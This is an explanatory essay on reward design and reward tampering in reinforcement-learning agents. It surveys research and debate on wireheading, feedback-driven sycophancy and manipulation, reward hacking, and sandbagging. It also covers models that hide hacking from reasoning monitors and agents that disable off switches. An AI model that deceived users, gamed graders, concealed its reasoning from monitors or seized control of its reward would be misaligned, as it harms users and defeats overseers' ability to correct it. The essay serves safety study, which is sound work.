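Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build an agent that learns from experience. Sequoia's investment announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describes a "superlearner" that starts without imitating people and learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company was worth $5 billion and planned to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. In those systems, the rules of the game defined winning. Ineffable doesn't appear to have published a reward function for its superlearner or said whether it will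 use the two-level scheme.

### Byrnes's criticism

Like Silver and Sutton, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects powerful AI to learn mainly by reinforcement. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that their plan for rewards would produce agents that don't care whether people live or die.

He asks what a very capable agent could do to maximise the rewards they suggest. An agent rewarded for a user's heart rate, sleep and steps could force the user to exercise forever and prevent anyone from switching it off. It could also strap the step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to lengthen their sleep. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result in five years' time could steal money to hire tutors, or bribe the examiner. Adding human feedback gives the agent a reason to force people to give it good feedback.

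In the paint shaker case, a user would notice the cheat and complain. Suppose Anna's counter shows 40,000 extra steps a day, which at a weight of 1 adds 40 points and puts the cheat ahead of all three of her plans. She rates the cheat 0, and the network removes steps from the reward. Byrnes accepts that such correction works for now. Developers train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward if they don't like it. He expects the method to fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle to plan around, just as someone packs a lunch when they think the cafeteria may be closed. Such an agent would behave well until its developers could no longer stop it.

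Byrnes mainly objects that the two-level scheme only chooses among reward functions. He imagines a network that sets the weights on a hundred measurements, guided by two buttons marked "good" and "bad", and he calls the possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

People seem to manage with imperfect rewards, which Byrnes attributes to their inborn social drives. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns where to get ice cream and what Ahmed wants. Most people will also feel somewhat inclined to respect the queue, especially if they admire Ahmed. An agent without social drives would learn the same facts but have no such inclination. Byrnes thinks that language models behave decently mostly because they acquired human habits by imitating text. If he is right,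 an agent that starts without imitation, as Sequoia describes Ineffable's agent, would lack those habits too.

Making the rewards short-term would reduce the danger, since an agent rewarded only for Anna's fitness in the next hour has little reason to take over a hospital. But it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes believes that a safe reward function probably exists but that nobody has found one.

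His examples show that simple mixes are dangerous when the agent is powerful enough to imprison its users, but not that every mix is dangerous. He invites readers to propose a reward function so that he can explain how an agent would exploit it. This is a good way to test a single proposal, but it doesn't prove that every proposal can be exploited.

One commenter on the post replied that reward hacking also makes agents less useful. An agent rewarded for impressive research papers may learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, and a million such agents wouldn't speed up research. Developers might therefore have to solve reward hacking before they could build anything powerful enough to be dangerous, and could then use the same solution to give agents good goals.

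Byrnes answered that developers can avoid useless work just by delaying the reward. They could promise an agent a reward for earning a billion dollars, but give the reward only after the money had been in the bank for some time and they had checked how the agent had earned it. The agent would then learn to produce real profits. But it would still have no concern for people, and it would behave only as long as it couldn't seize the button that delivers the reward. He doesn't think delay would work for AI safety research, because people can believe a wrong argument for years.

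The commenter's reply is stronger when cheating spoils the product, because a company will soon find out that its software doesn't run. The company has much less reason to fix an agent that satisfies its customers but harms someone else, so commercial pressure would solve only part of the problem.

In December 2025, Byrnes called for a field of reward function design. He estimated that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward function should be and nearly all the rest to maximising it. He saw the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers study how the brain learns from reward much more than what it finds rewarding. He suggested investigating how the human reward function sometimes produces compassion, and using the findings to invent new kinds of reward for machines.

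### How much a designer would have to specify

The paint shaker failure is easy to rule out once someone has described it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a designer would have to specify in advance to rule out every such failure.

In their model, the designer has a true reward function $r^*$, which scores each outcome from −1 to 1 by how much the designer would like it. An outcome is an entire course of events, such as everything that happens to an electricity grid over several years. The designer can't write $r^*$ down, so the agent gets a proxy reward function $\hat r$ instead. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

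They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An untrained robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal may rearrange the whole world to achieve it. The true reward is much lower in the second case because the robot is competent. A catastrophe is any result with a true reward below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

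One example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It gets reward when there are few outages and when the software passes tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading is too high, so the agent raises the permitted readings. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both changes raise its reward, and both make a disastrous blackout more likely. An agent that did nothing would have left the grid as safe as before.

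The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward function. In the simplest case, each outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Let $p$ be the chance that an outcome is safe, and $a$ the chance that the agent's environment allows it to bring that outcome about. If the average true reward is to reach $V^\dagger$, then

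$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{a}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{p} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-p}\right]$$

where $I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward. The general theorem has the same form. In place of $p$ it uses the average true reward from pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation.

The factor $1/a$ makes the minimum large. The agent looks for the outcome with the highest proxy reward that it can bring about. If each outcome is possible with a chance of one in a million, the agent will go through a million outcomes on average before it finds a possible one, so giving a few good outcomes the highest proxy rewards isn't enough. Suppose also that one outcome in a thousand is safe and the threshold is 0.5. The expression in brackets is then about 4 bits, and the proxy must contain about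 4 million bits. A person who chooses between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million such choices.

That would be demanding but possible. Marklund and colleagues get a much larger figure for the grid, because they estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and a long description doesn't make an outcome rare. If one in a thousand outcomes is safe, it takes only about ten bits to pick out a safe one, however long its description. Their figure is right only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

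The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same true reward. They argue that the minimum could stay just as high, because the outcomes in a group may be possible or impossible together. That seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the grid goes on working about as well as it does now", because an agent could almost always bring about something in that group, which would make $1/a$ close to 1. How far the theorem applies to real systems depends on whether the designer can describe such a group without leaving gaps.

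Two more assumptions suggest remedies: that the agent maximises the proxy without restraint, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

Developers can relax the first by limiting how hard an agent optimises, either by stopping its training early or by penalising it for moving far from a policy known to be harmless. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some degree of restraint will give a better average result than the harmless policy, however little information the designer supplies. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't specify how much restraint is right, and more restraint also means giving up some of what the agent could have achieved.

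The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. The designer can react to what the agent does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Silver and Sutton's scheme is close to this, so the theorem doesn't refute it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

Silver and Sutton say the user's feedback could be regarded as the agent's one overall reward. If it is, the theorem becomes relevant again, because "Maximise the user's ratings" is a rule the designer fixes in advance, even though the ratings come later. The rule is safe only if highly rated outcomes are also good for the user, and remain so when a capable agent looks for ways to raise the ratings.

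### When approval is the target

OpenAI had an early warning about this in the same month as Silver and Sutton's proposal. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update had made the model try too hard to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

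The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a candid answer 6 points and a flattering one 5. If the new signal adds 2 points for the candid answer and 4 for the flattering one, the flattering answer scores higher, 9 to 8, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

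Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for flattery. The company released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode isn't a fair test of grounded rewards, because a user usually clicks the button before acting on the advice. A man who asks whether to leave his job may like an encouraging answer today and regret following it in six months. Silver and Sutton would prefer to measure what happened to him. But they also suggest using the user's satisfaction to adjust the mix of rewards, and OpenAI's experience suggests that satisfaction can be a poor guide. OpenAI said only that user feedback had probably contributed to the problem, since it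 had changed several things at once.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of feedback more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to get good ratings from users simulated by other language models. The trained models acted as therapists and booking assistants, among other roles. Some learned to tell a user that a booking had gone through when the booking system had reported an error. In the therapy conversations, models learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who would reward them for it.

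The researchers also tested a population in which only 2% of users responded well to manipulation. The models learned to identify those users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. A language model can do this because its answer depends on what the user has written. Manipulating everybody would lower its average rating, but manipulating only the people who reward it raises its rating in 2% of conversations without lowering it in the others. A tester who sampled 50 conversations at random would expect to see only one vulnerable user.

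Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using another language model to remove manipulative conversations from the training data. These measures sometimes helped, but sometimes the models became manipulative in subtler ways. The experiments show that a model could become manipulative even if only a small number of users gave good ratings to bad advice. The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiments don't measure how many real people would give such ratings.

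Waiting before asking for feedback would catch the false bookings, because a user who arrives at a restaurant and finds no table will change the rating. It helps less with a user who has come to agree with the model's responses.

### Preferences the agent can change

In Anna's example, her ratings reveal what she already wanted, and the weights move towards it. But an assistant that talks to her every day for a year may also change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this possibility by making a person's current preferences, $\theta$, part of the state. The agent's actions can therefore change $\theta$, and with it the person's reward function $R_\theta$.

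A designer then has to decide which preferences should count. If $\theta_0$ describes the person's preferences at the start and $\theta_t$ their preferences at step $t$, two of the possible objectives are

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$$

The first uses the original preferences to evaluate everything, and the second evaluates each moment using the preferences the person has at the time. The two methods are the same if preferences never change.

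Suppose Anna wants to get fit so she can go hiking with friends. Her assistant can help with that, or it can quickly get her hooked on a streak of daily targets, until she skips the hikes to keep the streak going. These numbers for a ten-week period are also invented, and are based on the assumption that her preferences change immediately.

| What the assistant does | Total by Anna's original preferences | Total by her preferences at the time |
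|---|---|---|
| Helps her prepare for hikes | 60 | 60 |
| Gets her hooked on daily targets | 30 | 90 |

An assistant that maximises Anna's satisfaction from moment to moment will get her hooked. It can do this without deceiving her or interfering with the device that records her ratings, which would be reward tampering. She is sincerely satisfied, so her feedback doesn't lead to any change in the network's weights.

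Judging by her original preferences would prevent this, but it would also prevent changes she would welcome. The same rule would hold an adult to what they wanted at fifteen. It would also count every run as bad for someone who hates running but signs up hoping to enjoy it eventually.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these two. Another uses the preferences the person would have developed without the agent's influence, but it gives no credit for a change the person wanted the agent's help with. A more cautious one allows the agent to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences under consideration. That rules out both the obsession with daily targets and the running, because Anna's original preferences count against both. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight either can reward influence that people wouldn't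 want or is so cautious that the agent becomes much less useful.

Anna's friends might say the assistant has made her worse off, while Anna says she has never been happier with it. To decide who is right, a designer would need a measure of her wellbeing other than her approval.

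## Whether an agent pursues the reward signal itself

Suppose a designer used a perfect measure of Anna's wellbeing as the reward function. Her assistant would still receive each reward as a number, through a physical device such as a sensor or a memory chip. It could raise the number by helping Anna or by interfering with the device. If the assistant wants only a high number, and interfering is the more reliable way to get one, a perfect measure won't protect her.

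Researchers call pursuit of the reward signal itself wireheading, after the electrodes that let rats stimulate their own brains. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, describes wireheading as "almost by definition – the most rational thing to do" for an agent that wishes to maximise reward. Much of the dispute is about whether training produces agents with that wish.

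### The delusion box

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a device called the delusion box, which sits between an agent and the world and alters what the agent observes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes it as a function $d: O \to O$, where $O$ is the set of possible observations. For example, the box could show a cleaning robot spotless floors and a perfect score while dirt piled up.

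Ring and Orseau argue that a reinforcement learner would use the delusion box, because the box gives a constant reward of 1, while real work sometimes fails and so averages less than 1. The agent may not be sure that the box exists, so its choice also depends on $P(DB)$, its estimate of the probability that the box exists. Suppose real work earns an average of 0.8 per step, and reaching for a box that isn't there earns nothing. Reaching for the box is then worth $P(DB) \times 1$, so the agent prefers it once $P(DB)$ exceeds 0.8.

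They considered three other kinds of agent as well:

| What the agent seeks | Does it use the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | The box gives the maximum at every step. |
| A fixed goal, as quickly as possible | Yes | The box can show the goal already reached. |
| Correct predictions | Yes | The box's output is easier to predict than the world. |
| New knowledge | Not consistently | The box hides the world it wants to explore. |

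*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's formal arguments are not complete proofs. It suggests scoring the agent's learned model of the world instead of its observations. If a robot put a picture of a clean floor in front of its camera, its model would still include the dirt, so the picture would not raise its score. However, the designer has to locate the floor inside a model that the robot built, which may be difficult.

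### Cohen's six premises

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that any ordinary way of delivering reward creates the same problem as the delusion box. On their account, a designer would face the problem even without building such an unusual device.

In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the number is always right. A camera reads the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent has to work out whether its reward equals the number on the box or the number the camera records. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, these numbers are the same, so the agent can't tell from past experience which hypothesis is right.

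The agent could find out by putting a piece of paper showing a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would match the paper, which would refute the hypothesis about the box. From then on, it would try to keep a 1 in front of the camera. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains why this could be fatal for people. The agent could always use more energy to reduce the remaining risk to the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, so it would compete with us "for every joule of usable energy on Earth".

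Cohen goes through the premises in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. He says himself where several of them would fail:

| Premise about a very advanced agent | Who denies it, or where it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do. | The safety researcher Alex Turner doubts that training makes reward the thing an agent is after. |
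| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so values information. | Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that expects the worst of anything new. |
| 3. It isn't almost certain from the start that its reward depends on the world and not on the signal. | A chess program would be almost certain. |
| 4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little. | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would find a test expensive. |
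| 5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward. | An agent sealed in a room with its operator might have no such action. |
| 6. It can beat weaker opponents in any contest that it is possible to win. | Some people hope that several equally capable AI systems would hold one another back. |

The premises about planning, prior certainty and cost come together in one calculation. Suppose honest work earns the agent 0.6 per step, and that it could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera, if the camera's number is what counts. A test costs one step's reward. These numbers are invented:

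| Agent | Chance it gives to the camera hypothesis | Steps it cares about after the test | Expected gain from testing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, long-term | 10% | 1,000 | 40 | 0.6 |
| General, short-term | 10% | 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chess program | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.6 |

Only the long-term general agent has a reason to run the test. The chess program gives little weight to the hypothesis about the signal, which involves a planet, a computer and the people who run it, because "I get a reward for winning" is far simpler. For an agent that already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras to do its job, the hypothesis about the signal adds little complexity.

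One of the interviewers asked whether developers could teach the agent that the paper doesn't count by occasionally covering the camera and pressing a button to mark those rewards as mistakes. Cohen answered that all the evidence would also fit the hypothesis that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. That hypothesis is only a little more complicated than the earlier one, but enough such tricks might make it too complicated for the agent to give much weight to. Cohen would like someone to test this.

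He is more dismissive of the idea that rival systems would keep each other in check. He says two equally capable agents would do better to exclude people and cooperate to secure rewards for both of them. But his argument works only if the rivals also want to control their own rewards, so it gives no independent reason to accept the conclusion.

Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful designer could have avoided the problem. In his example, the designer has specified the goal perfectly, but the reward still has to reach the agent through something physical, and the agent can interfere with that.

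### Turner's reply

Turner agrees that an ideal reward maximiser would seize the signal. In 2022 he argued that reward is "not the optimization target" of the agents that training actually produces. His argument depends on what reward does during learning. A common rule for training a policy directly is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $a$ is the action the agent took in state $s$. The last factor is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make that action more likely, and the return $G$ determines how far to go. When the policy next has to act, its input is the state and not the return. The rule strengthens whatever led to the action, which need not have included any thought of reward.

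Turner gives the example of someone who eats pizza with friends after work. Before the first bite, they may have thought that the shop was nearby and that the company would be fun. The taste produces a reward, which strengthens those thoughts. Similarly, suppose that whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, an engineer presses a reward button. The robot gets better at noticing and carrying rubbish. If it later works out what the button does, it can also predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish. A robot that has come to care about rubbish would therefore leave the button alone.

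Theorems that guarantee a learner will find the policy with the highest return assume that it tries every action often enough. A robot that never presses the button never gets the update that would make pressing more likely. If it pressed the button by accident early in training, it might well learn to do so again, so Turner would keep the button out of reach until the robot understood what the button did.

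Cohen finds it hard to believe that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. He also describes an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. It has to learn during each game what counts as success, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. The agent can interfere with that observation, whatever it is.

This narrows the disagreement. In Cohen's terms, a program that "just wants to win at chess" is almost certain that its reward comes from winning. On that reading, Turner claims that training often produces this kind of fixed aim, even in capable agents. Cohen claims that such an agent would be too rigid for work in which it has to learn the goal along the way. People learn new tasks without treating the boss's praise as the purpose of the job, which suggests that flexibility and fixed aims can go together,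 though it doesn't show that training a machine would combine them.

The answer may also depend on the algorithm. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern holds that a broad range of algorithms do aim at reward. For example, an agent might learn to predict its rewards and then search for the plan with the highest predicted total. If its model of the world includes the wire that carries the reward, the search can find a plan to take over the wire, even if the agent has never tampered with it before.

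In 2022, Turner thought that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for the learning rule to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so he now thinks it more likely that training could strengthen an interest in reward. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that pursues the reward signal above other goals.

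### Refusal and addiction in people

People learn from reward and can find out how that learning works, so they provide a rough test of whether such agents pursue reward itself. Drugs and electrodes can deliver reward without any of the achievements that normally bring it. The kind of agent Cohen describes would want them as soon as it understood this, and plan to secure a supply for life. Yet few people who read about the patient B-19 and his button want an electrode. A mother who learns that her son's laugh activates her reward circuits goes on caring about her son. Turner's explanation is that people come to love their families and friends long before they hear of dopamine, and they judge the electrode by what they already love.

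Refusing brain surgery is weaker evidence than it seems, because the surgery is dangerous and hard to obtain. Turner himself guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. If he is right, people care about something close to reward, among other things.

Addiction fits his account in one respect. People rarely become addicted to a drug because they read that it is intensely rewarding. They usually try it for some other reason, such as pain or the company of friends, and the drug then strengthens whatever led them to take it. But already caring about friends and family doesn't always protect people from addiction, and someone who sincerely wants to quit smoking can try repeatedly and still fail.

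People are also vulnerable because they never stop learning. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure of success that its learning process uses. An agent whose learning is switched off after training only acts, whereas people act and learn at the same time. A model that no longer learns wouldn't form a habit from tampering with its reward once, but the kind of agent Silver and Sutton want could form one, because it would learn from its own experience for years.

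Turner also compares training to evolution, which selected people for fitness without making them care about it. He argues that selecting agents for reward needn't make them care about reward either. Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser that learns only from real lives, and it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A learning algorithm with a good model of the world can train a policy on imagined situations before they occur, so he expects fewer gaps between what it selects for and what the agent pursues.

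### Tests on trained models

A model that aims to satisfy its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and a model that aims to do the task will behave identically whenever the grader rewards doing the task. Cheating doesn't settle which kind of model a developer has. A model that writes the expected answers into its program to pass the tests may be pursuing reward, or it may have learned that programming consists of passing tests. Turner argues that nearly all the cheating in language models so far looks like this, and that attempts to alter the reward process itself are rare. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, models that had learned to game easier tasks rewrote their own reward function in well under 1% of trials.

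In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found a way to separate the two motives. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

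They did this with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from earlier and later in a training run meant only to improve capabilities. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version mostly did what it had learned the grader wanted, whatever that was. A growing tendency to believe documents doesn't fully explain this. In a related set of coding tests, the researchers also used documents that described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved. Over the run, the models' response to the grader's preferences grew, while their response to these other documents changed comparatively little.

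The researchers used training to change the model's beliefs because a capable model may recognise a preference written into the prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 also treated such a choice as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

They applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and to versions that other researchers had trained to reward hack. On average, the original model's behaviour shifted 33 percentage points towards whatever the grader was said to reward, while the behaviour of the reward-hacking versions shifted 86 points. This is some evidence that the two phenomena are not entirely separate, since practice at gaming tests made the models more responsive to graders in general.

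These results are the best support so far for the view that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue its grader's approval. They don't establish Cohen's conclusion, because the o3 versions had no safety training and following a grader's preferences is much less extreme than taking control of the grader. The test also can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its aims.

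Some models mention their graders without prompting. On tests designed to bring this out, the two o3 versions reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts. One was asked for an odd number, noticed that a grader was rewarding even ones, and gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained access to the correct answers. It deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

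Developers can lose this kind of evidence if training acts directly on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which this happened. The run did not contribute to any released model. Over its course, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run.

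If the 26% rise means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from a reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight OpenAI model, to follow written rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Then they rewarded it for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded models for fully answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models trained to follow the rules reached 60% in the same number of steps, and by 120 steps their rate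 was about the same as the original model's.

The reasoning differed between the two kinds of model. Of the harmful answers from the models with the rules, 92% included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". Only 34% of the original model's harmful answers did so, and they often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. The same reward therefore produced similar behaviour through different reasoning. Turner's account would predict this, since it holds that reward strengthens whatever reasoning led to the answer. But the experiment gives little reason to hope that good values acquired early will prevent later training from changing them.

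The results for cheating were similar. The researchers trained models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating, then tested them on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. On one set of problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the rules also learned to cheat, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating.

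Models that learn to cheat on some tasks can also become more likely to cheat on others. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on examples of hacking that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where it did serious harm. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the hacking to spread. Højmark and colleagues cite a late 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and others for the broader finding that training on open reward hacking increases misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training.

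In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good for users, but it doesn't show what the models are pursuing, because a model that wanted its grader's approval would also stop cheating if it expected the grader to notice.

### One reward function, several goals

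Suppose three cleaning robots were trained with the same reward, and each earned one point for each gram on its scale. After training, one aims for a clean floor, another for weight on its scale, and the third for points. In a house where dirt is the only thing to collect, all three clean equally well and earn the same reward.

The designer can expose the robot that wants weight by leaving a brick on the floor and giving no points for it. That robot picks up the brick and earns nothing for it, so further training will change it. The robot that wants points leaves the brick alone because it has learned that bricks earn nothing. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about language models. Developers usually correct a wrong goal by adding situations in which it leads to the wrong behaviour, but an agent that correctly predicts its grader does whatever earns reward in every situation they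 add, so there is nothing to penalise in training.

A designer who builds the planning process directly can also make the agent judge every plan by its current reward function, much as Dewey's agent does with its utility function. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe such an agent in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The agent would gain nothing by rewriting the function to score everything 1, because it would judge that plan by the function it has now. This doesn't by itself stop the agent from feeding the function false observations. It also requires the designer to write down how the agent plans, whereas large language models learn to plan through training.

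Choosing a reward function therefore doesn't by itself determine an agent's goal. It rules out goals that would have earned too little during training, but many may remain. The goal the agent ends up with also depends on what it had learned before, what it tried, and whether it could reach the source of its reward. Even a designer who has written exactly the right reward function still has to find out which goal the agent learned, and can't do that from its score.

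## Treating reward as evidence of what is wanted

A designer could also build a cleaning robot that treats its points as evidence of what its owner wants. The robot would try to do what the owner wants, but it would start out unsure what that is and use its points to find out. It would gain nothing by tampering with the points, just as a doctor checking a patient for fever gains nothing by cooling the thermometer.

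### Acting or asking

Suppose such a robot finds loose papers on a desk. The owner wants them either cleared away or kept, and the robot gives each possibility a 50% chance. It moves one scrap, and its reward sensor gives a high reading. A working sensor does this only if the owner wants the papers cleared, but one sensor in five is stuck and always reads high. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{cleared} \mid \text{high}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.83$$

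Clearing the desk is worth 10 if the owner wants that, and −40 if the owner needed the papers. Leaving them is worth 0. Asking subtracts 1 because it interrupts the owner, who then gives the right answer. Clearing the desk immediately has an expected value of $0.83 \times 10 - 0.17 \times 40 \approx 1.7$. Asking first has an expected value of $0.83 \times 10 - 1 \approx 7.3$, so the robot asks.

More readings from the same sensor wouldn't help, because a stuck sensor stays stuck. Readings from other sensors do help, if each breaks independently of the rest:

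| High readings from separate sensors | Chance that the owner wants the desk cleared | Value of clearing without asking | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −15 | 4 |
| 1 | 83% | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 96% | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 99% | 9.6 | 8.9 |

After three high readings, the robot stops asking.

### A game with a hidden reward function

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats this kind of situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state and both players' actions, but only the human knows the parameter $\theta$. The robot observes the state and what the human does, updates its beliefs about $\theta$, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the human the most reward. It can do this without taking on the human's desires, so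 a robot that watches someone in the morning should learn to make them coffee without wanting coffee itself.

Their main theorem is that the two players can do as well as possible even if the robot considers only the current state and its current beliefs about $\theta$, not how it arrived at them. This makes the best policies much easier to compute, though still hard.

The game also gives the human a reason to teach. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paper clip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paper clip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and at first the robot considers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects the human to ignore it would conclude only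 that $\theta$ is below 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's two items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

An expert's normal way of doing a task is therefore not always the best way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this on a simulated map with 500 randomly chosen sets of reward parameters. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a demonstration designed to teach also visited other good spots. Robots did better after the teaching demonstration than after the expert's.

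Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that can disable its own off switch. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Let $U$ be the value of the action to the human. If the human permits it exactly when $U$ is not negative, then proposing it beats the robot's best alternative by

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

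This value is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. After one reading in the desk example, the two terms are 8.3 and 6.7, so the owner's decision is worth 6.7 to the robot, or 5.7 after subtracting 1 for asking.

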